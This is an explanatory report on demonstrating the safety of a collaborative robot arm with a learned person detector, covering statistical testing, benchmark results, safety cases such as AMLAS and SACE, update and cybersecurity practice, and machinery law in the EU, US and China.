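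Importance sampling can estimate the real-world miss rate from tests that focus on hard cases. It weights each miss by how often its situation occurs in real use compared with how often it occurs in the tests. Suppose a worker kneels behind a pallet in one approach in 10,000, but the tester uses this situation for 500 of 1,000 trials and sees 10 misses there and none elsewhere. The miss rate behind the pallet is 2%, which contributes about one miss in 500,000 real approaches. This works only if the tester knows how common the hard cases are and the search can reach every kind of case the detector gets wrong. If a search finds no misses, it may not have tested the situations that cause them.

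### Simulation and earlier evidence

A simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight, but its results may differ greatly from real-world results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) cites a controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real trials of the same task.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) correct for differences between simulation and reality by running some tests twice, once on the real robot and once in a matching simulation. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 700 simulated runs, but in 60 paired tests its success rate is 10 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation. The corrected estimate is 70%, and its margin of error depends largely on the 60 pairs.

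One test of combining real and simulated trials used a real robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. The method needed 20–25% fewer real trials when real and simulated scores were moderately or strongly correlated (0.59 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect). In a third case, the correlation was about zero and the method saved no trials. Simulation helps only when the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. The real tests must also be a random sample of the conditions that matter.

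That makes simulation useful for estimating an average but much less useful for showing that a miss is extremely rare. Even if all 60 pairs agreed, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 5% of cases by the rule of three, and running millions more simulated approaches would not reduce that figure.

An assessor may also have reasons for confidence before testing begins, such as the record of a similar detector. Conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), combines this prior confidence with the test results. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief.

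For example, suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the detector has at most one dangerous miss in 10 million hours, ten times better than required. In the worst case that fits this belief, the other 20% of the probability lies just above one miss in a million hours. The odds in favour of the detector start at 4 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. After t million clean hours they have grown by a factor of e^(0.9t), so

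t = ln(19 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.9 = 1.7

The test shrinks from 3 million hours to 1.7 million, and with 90% prior confidence it would shrink to about 0.8 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high prior confidence could make testing feasible. This is true in principle, but here even 90% confidence would require 95 years of testing with one arm. The result also depends heavily on the prior confidence, so it is only as reliable as the evidence used to justify that confidence.

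Evidence from one site can sometimes support a claim about another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) allows this for self-driving cars when the assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Evidence about the handover arm might likewise still apply if the arm moved to an identical bench under the same lamps, but it would not if the arm moved to a darker hall.

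### Near misses

Late detections are probably more common than complete misses, so they can warn of a problem sooner. If the detector starts to find workers only when they are a few centimetres closer than last month, the lens may be dirty. Late detections and other near misses give early warning only if they share causes with accidents and the safety margin shrinks gradually before it disappears.

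Excessive contact force often gives a safety monitor little warning. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of vision-language-action models against safety limits. When a force exceeded its limit, it typically did so for 50 to 200 milliseconds, with little build-up. A carried object that tilted too far usually stayed tilted for more than a second. A monitor therefore has a better chance of detecting excessive tilt while it is happening than of predicting excessive force.

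### Finishing the task and finishing it safely

Most robot benchmarks record only whether the robot completed the task. Fan and colleagues added eight kinds of safety check to two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks, and applied each check only to tasks where it made sense. For example, a run counted as unsafe if a contact force exceeded 200 N, the arm pushed an unrelated object more than 5 mm, or the arm tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees.

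Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one limit. Models with higher success rates were not necessarily safer. Among five kitchen models tested under the same conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits. Raising the force limit to 500 N would reduce the average share of unsafe kitchen runs from 51% to 23%. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every model broke a limit, so the problem may lie in the task or the rule. The simulator also calculates brief impacts imprecisely. In a small pilot on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 34%.

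None of the simulated scenes contained a person. The 200 N limit is loosely based on the contact limits for people, but it is higher than the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. A run that passes every check could therefore still injure the worker at the bench. The benchmark is strong evidence that task success is a poor measure of safety, but it cannot show that a model is safe to work beside.

The labels can also help improve a model. Fan and colleagues took 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe run and one unsafe run, and trained a model to prefer the safe one. On one set of tabletop tasks, the model's average share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell by less than one percentage point.

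### Is the new model better?

Developers often replace a model because the new one scored higher, but many tests are too small to support the comparison. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands. Of the 89 papers that reported experiments on a real robot, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among those that gave the number of trials per task or condition, the most common number was ten.

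Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks, which narrows the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per model, according to *Physical AI*.

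Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure, and by using a sequential test, which lets them check the results as they arrive and stop early without raising the risk of a false conclusion. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two. Abuelsamen reports that, with graded scores, 18 trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. The tester has to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops an ordinary test as soon as the new model is ahead will often be wrong.

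Testing each task only once can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave language models questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Of all wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

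### Errors that make a robot look safer

Testing in familiar rooms is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the robot already works in the laboratory. If a mobile robot completes 100 trips without incident in each of three rooms, the test covers 300 trips but only three rooms, so it is weak evidence about how the robot will perform in a fourth. Abuelsamen cites a benchmark in which changing one feature of the scene cut success by a third to a half, and changing all of them together cut it by more than three quarters. To support a claim about new rooms, developers need to test the robot in a sample of rooms they have not used for training.

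Dropping aborted runs removes the most informative ones. Suppose a supervisor stops 12 of 300 runs because the arm is getting too close, and the report lists 288 clean runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the collision rate. If 3 of the 12 would have ended in a collision, that upper limit is about 2.6%, and if all 12 would have, it is about 6.5%. Failed runs also tend to be more dangerous. In SafeVLA-Bench, 58% of them broke a safety limit, compared with 22% of successful runs.

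A safe outcome after a stop does not show whether the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using the log to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, but the answer depends on the model used. The tester can at least report the limit twice, once counting the doubtful runs as clean and once counting them as collisions. The log also has to distinguish missed people from needless stops. Salako and Muhammad found that without this detail, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make software look more reliable than it is.

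Changing the model between tests restarts the count of trials. If developers run 300 clean trials but retrain the detector after the first 100 and again after the second 100, only the last 100 apply to the version they deliver, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 3% instead of 1%. *Physical AI* points out that changing the control rate or the number of past images the model receives also changes the system under test. If the developers retrain on the cases the detector missed, they need new cases for the next test, because the old ones are now training data.

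Regular updates make the 3 million hours even harder to reach. A fleet of 1,000 arms running nonstop collects about 730,000 hours in a month, so a supplier that updates the detector monthly would replace each version after about a quarter of the test.

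## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

Distance calculations, performance levels and test results each cover part of the handover arm's safety, but the employer has to show that together they are enough for this bench. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), standards for road vehicles, railways and radioactive waste recommend safety cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps to submit one.

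### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the arm stops before anyone walking up to the bench can reach it". Measured stopping times are evidence for it. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, which here uses the separation formula. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim applies, for instance only with parts of up to 5 kg. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides each claim into smaller ones until evidence supports every branch.

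An integrator who works through a standard clause by clause may mark a requirement for documented stopping times as met using measurements from an empty gripper. In a safety case, the same measurements would have to support a claim about an arm carrying 5 kg, so a reviewer is more likely to notice the mismatch. But clauses preserve lessons from past accidents, and two assessors will usually agree on whether the integrator has met a clause. A good safety case therefore uses compliance as evidence wherever a suitable standard exists.

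The learned person detector needs more argument because functional safety requirements for AI are still in development. Germany has an application rule for autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the rule as covering autonomous systems within the scope of the EU's Machinery Directive.

### A safety case for the bench

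Suppose the certified scanner stops the arm when someone comes within 1.19 m. The camera's learned detector also stops it when someone standing outside that distance leans in. A short safety case could look like this:

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The arm is acceptably safe when it hands parts to a worker at this bench | The three branches below | Blunt parts up to 5 kg, trained adults, speed up to 1.0 m/s, fixed layout and lighting |
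| Certified stop | The arm comes to rest before anyone walking up can reach it | Separation calculation, stopping times measured with a 5 kg part, failure-rate calculation for level d | Nobody runs, and nothing blocks the scanner |
| Learned detector (**weakest link**) | The arm stops when someone outside the scanner's field leans in | 300 clean trials | Same camera, detector version and work clothes as in the trials |
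| Conditions left | The arm stops and stays stopped when a stated condition no longer holds | Tests with a lamp off, a covered lens and an overweight part | Something or someone notices the change |

The learned detector is the weakest part of the system because the scanner cannot back it up when someone leans in. At best, the 300 trials support a miss rate below 1%. If people lean in ten times a shift, the detector could still miss about one person every ten shifts.

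More trials would help, but changing the design is easier. If the integrator widens the scanner's field to 1.69 m, the distance calculated earlier for someone leaning over the bench, the safety case need only claim that the detector can add stops but never cancel or delay one. An engineer can check this from the wiring and the controller's program without knowing the detector's miss rate. However, people walking past will stop the arm more often.

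The last branch also has a gap, because a light sensor can detect a failed lamp and a force sensor can detect an overweight part, but neither can distinguish a trained worker from a visitor. Keeping visitors out depends on a supervisor or a locked door, and the safety case should list this as an assumption. Unfamiliar camera images are another problem. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes a framework that checks for unfamiliar inputs when it estimates a person's pose and again when it predicts their movement.

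Tsai and colleagues recommend also stating in such a claim who may change or bypass the protection. At the bench, the integrator's engineer might be allowed to do so, but not the shift supervisor.

### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building the learned component's part of the case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages. Each produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

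| Stage | What the developers do | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out from the hazards what the component must do, whatever its technology | Stop the arm when someone leans in |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into measurable performance and robustness | Find heads and hands in any posture, within a set time |
| 3. Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, in separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Images from the real camera height, with gloves and hoods |
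| 4. Learning | Train and select a model, and log the reasons for each choice | Record why fewer misses justified more false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently on data its developers have not seen | A second team films other workers in difficult poses |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the real system, plan for its errors and monitor the assumptions | Repeat the tests on the bench's own computer |

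The second stage is probably the hardest to get right. The guidance includes an example requirement to identify anyone in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 93%. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, so if half the test images contain a person, a detector could reach 93% while missing 14% of the people. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, but they leave the acceptable figure to the risk assessment of the whole system. A team can therefore follow every stage and still have a detector that misses too many people.

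The way labellers resolve disagreements can also affect a model's accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote. At the bench, labellers could also disagree about whether a glove visible behind a pallet counts as a person.

In the last stage, the developers may need to compress the network to run it on a small computer, which can make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues would therefore repeat the verification on the final hardware.

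*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for a learned pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake. The process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence, a lot of work for one component. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends sepsis treatment. These examples show that developers can complete the process, but not that it makes products safer. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

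AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say their focus is not on large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. A vision-language-action model fits neither version well, so if one controls the handover arm, the safety case should rely on the scanner and the safety filter rather than on claims about the model. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly advises limiting safety claims for nuclear robots to specific parts of the system and considering hardware measures that compensate for software errors.

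### SACE and UL 4600

AMLAS has a companion for whole systems, SACE, also from York. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) split the top claim into two claims, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it.

SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and decide how the system should operate safely. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design and manage any failures the design could introduce. The last two stages cover operation outside the defined context, and verification. The description of the context must be detailed enough to reveal hazards. For example, listing "doors" is not enough if the robot's laser cannot detect translucent ones.

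Stage 7, on leaving the context, matters most for a robot that moves around. Suppose the handover arm is on a mobile base that may operate only in light above 300 lux. Its light sensor is imprecise, so the designer sets the base to stop at 350 lux. The base may resume only above 400 lux, so that a flickering lamp doesn't make it stop and start repeatedly.

The designer also has to choose what the robot does after it leaves the context. If it hands control to a person, that person may need time to take over safely. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. If a remote operator needed as long, a base moving at 1.0 m/s would travel 35 m in that time. The base should therefore stop before calling for help.

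At least one published paper applies SACE to a robot. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024), Mulvana, Hawkins and Osborne used it to build a safety case for a robotic glovebox, a sealed box in which a robot would help process nuclear material. They offered the case to the UK's nuclear regulator as an example. Because the case covers an initial design, it shows that SACE can organise a safety argument about a robot, but it gives little evidence of how well that argument would remain valid once the robot is in use.

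SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and excludes safety management after deployment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, does cover safety after deployment. It requires a safety case, independent assessment, and field indicators that show whether the claims still hold. It also lists many topics and pitfalls for the developer to address, but it sets no general pass mark for performance. It has mainly been used for self-driving vehicles, and many of its prompts concern traffic, so for the handover arm it would serve best as a checklist for reviewers looking for omissions.

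### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

An integrator who has already sold a robot arm wants the safety case to conclude that it is safe. This can lead to confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlook evidence that doesn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this bias among the published criticisms of assurance cases, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

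The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that they had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct.

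Requiring independent review helps, but the review can also fail. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had failed too. A reviewer needs enough time and expertise to check the evidence, and the authority to refuse approval.

Another reply is to include counter-evidence in the safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and a critic of safety cases, has argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. At the bench, a reviewer could write the strongest objection beside each claim, such as "the detector may miss someone in dark overalls who leans in from behind a pallet". The team would then have to test that situation, change the design or leave the objection visible. They would also keep failed trials in the record.

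The criticism is right about the incentive, but people who check compliance clause by clause can also have the conclusion already in mind. A written argument at least gives a sceptical reviewer specific claims to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to retain the practice but with shorter documents called "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong.

### What to retest after a change

A safety case applies to one version of the system in one setting. If each piece of evidence lists the versions and conditions it depends on, an engineer can trace a change to the claims it affects:

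| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New detector version | All results from the old version, including its response time | Verification on unseen data, timing and trials at the bench |
| Gripper that is 2 kg heavier | Stopping times and contact forces | Both sets of measurements, and the calculations that use them |
| Pallet moved beside the bench | The camera's view and the assumption that nobody can be trapped there | The view check and part of the risk assessment |
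| New worker who uses a wheelchair | Assumptions about posture, reach and what the scanner detects | Distance checks and detector trials with a wheelchair |

The heavier gripper would lower the speed limit for contact with the chest from 0.54 to 0.51 m/s, and it could lengthen the separation distance, as a heavier part does. Moving the pallet affects neither figure, so the engineer doesn't need to repeat those measurements.

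The wider scanner field also reduces the testing required for detector updates. If people rely on the detector to stop the arm, every new version needs new trials. If the detector can only add stops, a new version cannot weaken the certified stop, as long as the engineer confirms that the detector and the certified stop are still separate. The team would still test for needless stops.

Some changes also create legal duties for whoever makes them.

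### Releasing and reversing an update

The AMLAS guidance applies the same deployment process to every update. It also suggests shadow deployment, in which the new version runs in the real setting while a stable system stays in control. At the bench, the new detector could process live camera images without controlling the arm's stop. Ten benches with one approach a minute each would provide 24,000 approaches in a week of five eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can use the scanner's log to find people the detector missed as they walked up, but they have to watch video to find missed people who only leaned in.

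Shadow deployment is less useful for a new motion planner, because people react to how the arm moves and a planner in shadow mode does not move it. The employer could instead try the planner at reduced speed on one arm, then on a few, before releasing it to all the arms.

The team should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old version. For a detector that people rely on, one missed person could be enough. The team should also restore the old version's settings, because nobody has tested last month's detector with this month's camera calibration. The arm should stand still during the switch, and a person at the bench should restart it afterward.

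### Monitoring and incident records

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that could make those requirements unsuitable. In their example, users of a deployed system that helps diagnose prostate cancer discovered a hazard the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

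A separate program can handle some of the online checks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case study from a robotics competition in which the tool ROSMonitoring checked the separation distance between a gantry robot and a human operator. For the handover arm, a useful check would count how often the scanner detects someone the camera has missed. The count needs a denominator, such as the number of approaches, because a busy week will produce more misses even if the detector has not changed.

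Incident records should include the software versions, the part, the arm's speed, and the sensor readings from the seconds before and after. They should also cover near misses, because the automatic protection may have failed even if a supervisor pressed the emergency stop in time to prevent an injury. Tsai and colleagues recommend recording such an intervention in tests as a rescue, not as a success for the robot, and the same rule makes sense in the workplace. Workers also need to know that if they report a near miss, they won't be punished for leaning over the bench.

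Each record should be checked against the safety case. If people lean in 50 times a shift instead of ten, according to the log, the detector's 1% limit allows an average of one missed person every two shifts, even though the detector has not changed.

### Remote access as a safety matter

Someone who can change the arm's settings over a network can remove its protection without breaking any part of it. Suppose the arm normally runs at 0.5 m/s with a scanner field of 0.79 m, the distance calculated earlier for that speed. If an attacker or a careless technician raises the speed to 1.0 m/s, the field needs to grow to 1.19 m. If it stays at 0.79 m, the arm will stop too late. The failure-rate calculation for level d would not reveal the problem.

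Prather and Keller's study group warns that humanoids, too, are targets for malicious control because of their constant network connections. An attacker could drive a mobile robot to people, whereas a fixed arm can hit only those within its reach.

The employer can keep remote access off until someone at the bench turns it on for a limited time. Changes to speed limits and scanner fields can require a physical key at the controller. The controller should accept only updates with a valid digital signature, which shows that the file came from the supplier unaltered. It should also refuse old versions with known security flaws, because an attacker could otherwise use the rollback function to reinstall one.

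Tsai and colleagues propose testing such controls by sending unauthorised commands and checking which reach the motors. They also point out that an authorised command can still be dangerous. An attacker with a stolen password would pass every login check, so the scanner and safety filter have to check the arm's motion no matter who sent the command.

Security updates can conflict with retesting, because a supplier may want to close a security hole within hours, while repeating the detector trials could take weeks. The integrator can avoid much of this conflict by putting the network connection on a separate computer that cannot change the safety settings. That computer can then be updated without changing the tested parts. If the flaw is in the safety controller itself, the employer can disconnect the arm from the network and keep using the tested version until the new one is ready. This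 is practical for an arm bolted to a bench, but a mobile robot that needs the network to navigate may have to stay parked.

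## Meeting the law in the EU, the US and China

A manufacturer needs more than a sound safety case to sell a robot. In the EU, it must also complete a **conformity assessment**, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The US and China rely more on other duties. In all three places, a voluntary standard can carry a lot of legal weight.

### From voluntary standard to legal presumption

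EU machinery law sets broad requirements and leaves most of the numbers to standards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires designers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, but it gives no separation distance or force limit. A manufacturer may meet this requirement in any way that works. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who uses an unlisted standard has to make the full case that the machine complies.

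On 7 September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the European versions of the 2025 robot standard, EN ISO 10218-1 and -2, to the list. According to IBF Solutions, the listing had been in doubt because of an unresolved copyright issue that followed a European Court of Justice ruling.

The listing lasts only 135 days. It applies under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, and the Commission's decision repeals the Directive's entire list from that day. The robot standards need a new listing under the Regulation.

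IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the Commission expects to publish the first new list before the end of 2026 and to carry over the vast majority of current standards. The list does not seem to have appeared yet. The Commission may also restrict the presumption where a standard does not cover a new requirement. In October 2026 it gave an example for machines that roll rubber and plastics, where the presumption might be restricted for tampering, control systems and moving parts. ISO 10218 could face similar restrictions. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but the Regulation also has new wording on the psychological stress of working with a machine.

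If the new listing came late, the handover arm's integrator could still use ISO 10218, but would have to show separately how the cell meets each requirement. The integrator would not need an outside assessor, because industrial robots are not among the products for which the European Union prescribes special procedures. Those products include logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Makers of these two may assess them themselves only if they follow listed standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover every relevant requirement. A restriction could therefore matter more to the scanner's maker than to the arm's integrator.

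An arm without a gripper or a task usually counts as partly completed machinery. Whoever turns it into a working application becomes the manufacturer, signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. This includes an employer that builds a cell for its own use.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

The European Union requires manufacturers of some products to involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. These products include any safety component that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The rule also covers such a system inside a larger machine, but the notified body then assesses only that system. It may examine a sample product, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check a single unit. The manufacturer must involve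 a notified body even if it follows a listed standard.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning at the bench clearly qualifies, but lawyers and assessors can disagree about one that its developers froze before sale. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm article, interprets the duty as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* similarly argues that a system with fixed parameters may still count if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing and AI services, so it would benefit from a broad rule. In a longer version, Intertek (2025) acknowledges that the vast majority of deployed AI systems no longer learn.

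The wording seems to favour the narrow reading. If every trained network counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour during the product's life, and a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve.

But the narrow reading would leave the rule with little to cover. The Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even while it is learning, so few manufacturers are likely to sell a safety function that keeps learning. The Regulation also requires outside assessment partly because of uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty applies to a frozen detector too.

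The dispute probably makes little difference for a detector that a supplier sells separately as a safety device. Such a product also counts as a device that detects people, so the supplier needs either a notified body or listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Suitable standards for learned detectors do not seem to exist yet. The EU asked for new standards on self-evolving safety functions by 20 January 2026, but the standards bodies missed that date for some of the work.

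The dispute matters more to an integrator who builds a frozen detector into a single cell. The integrator could probably avoid it by widening the scanner's field to 1.69 m, as in the safety case, because they would no longer rely on the detector to reduce any risk.

### Changing a machine after delivery

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole machine. If it belongs to an assembly of machines and the change affects the safety of that machine alone, the duties do not extend to the rest of the assembly. The European Union applies this to physical and digital changes that meet all of these conditions:

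- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Mounting the handover arm on a mobile base would almost certainly count as a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer had planned for it. The base can run into people, it needs a scanner linked to the safety controls, and it might tip over. The employer would need a new conformity assessment and would have to sign the declaration of conformity.

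Fitting a heavier gripper might not make the employer the manufacturer under the legal test. If the employer only has to lower the arm's speed, the machine needs no new protective device and is no less stable. The employer still has to repeat the stopping and contact measurements, because the test doesn't determine whether the arm is safe.

If the supplier foresaw monthly detector updates and covered them in the original assessment, installing one is not a substantial modification. Replacing the scanner with camera software from another company probably is, if the employer makes the change and it both makes the arm riskier and requires new protective devices. The machine must also log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload. The log would help an investigator find out which detector was running on the day of an accident.

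People who modify their own machines at home for their own use do not become manufacturers. The Regulation also excludes household appliances that fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, so the maker of a home robot must first work out which law applies.

### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. These duties were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, alongside the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, stopped them from applying directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a type of law that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. The requirements, which include quality management, monitoring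 after sale and reports of serious incidents, must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety in standards, describes the change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

Industry mainly argues that nobody should have to assess the same product twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment of an AI component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine. This simplifies the process, particularly for a small integrator. However, the AI Act already allowed manufacturers to include its risk and quality checks in their existing procedures, so there may have been less duplication than industry suggests.

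Worker representatives have argued against the change, and Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* makes their case. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article warns that workers will lack AI-specific protection until August 2028.

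Machinery would face much of that wait anyway, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other products, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery therefore falls behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline. In that case, the AI Act's duties would start automatically for a lift but not for the handover arm.

Social Europe also overstates its case when it says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the control systems of self-evolving machines must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. If the forklift's network is frozen, whether this duty applies depends on the disputed definition. The article's concern about the driver's access is justified, because the records are only for national authorities checking conformity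 and the driver would have no right under this rule to see them.

IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes an interim rule that lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own. This helps companies prepare, but it is not a complete solution because the standards are optional and the presumption of conformity concerns AI requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

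Social Europe reports that the Commission has launched a proposal for the delegated act, but no draft text seems to be public. Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

### The United States

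The US has no equivalent of the CE marking for industrial robots, and OSHA has no standard specific to them. OSHA's general rules on machine guarding and lockout apply, and the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers much of the rest. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible measure would have reduced it.

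The 2025 edition of the American robot standard, R15.06, is the national adoption of ISO 10218:2025. OSHA cannot penalise an employer merely for departing from R15.06, but it can use the standard as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and had a practical remedy. If the handover arm crushed someone's hand because the scanner's field was too short, the employer could hardly argue that nobody had recognised the danger.

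A learned detector that misses a kneeling worker is a harder case, because no comparable standard sets an acceptable miss rate. The employer's position would be weaker if it had removed a scanner that would have stopped the arm. Modifying the arm does not end the employer's general duty. An injured worker can usually claim workers' compensation and may also be able to sue the robot's maker over a defect.

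Robots for the home fall under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Most consumer products need no government approval before sale, but a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours. If a home robot's logs showed that its detector repeatedly missed toddlers, the maker might have to report this even if the robot had not hurt anyone.

### China

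China's national standards are either mandatory (numbered GB) or recommended (numbered GB/T). Companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard. A recommended standard can also become binding, because the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose the standards they apply and to make products that meet them. In workplaces, the Work Safety Law requires safety equipment to meet national or industry standards, including when someone modifies it.

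China's long-standing standard for industrial robots, GB 11291, follows older editions of ISO 10218, so a manufacturer whose robot arm meets the 2025 edition should check the Chinese requirements separately.

China's new humanoid standards would not apply to a fixed arm, and Beijing Daily describes their speed limit near people as a suggestion. For humanoid shows, the Civil Code may matter more, because it makes operators of public venues liable if they fail in their duty to protect visitors.

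### What the handover arm would need

The table covers the case where an integrator delivers the fixed arm after 20 January 2027. In the last column, the worker relies on a frozen learned detector to stop the arm when someone leans in.

| Place | Certified scanner only | With the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The integrator's own conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity and CE marking | The same, plus a notified body for the detector if it counts as self-evolving, and the new AI requirements once they apply |
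| US | No federal approval; the employer follows the guarding and lockout rules and uses R15.06 to show that it has dealt with recognised hazards | The same duties, plus test evidence to defend the choice of detector, since R15.06 gives no miss rate to cite |
| China | Compliance with mandatory standards and any others the company has declared; a scanner that meets the standards for safety equipment | The same duties, with the detector also treated as safety equipment |
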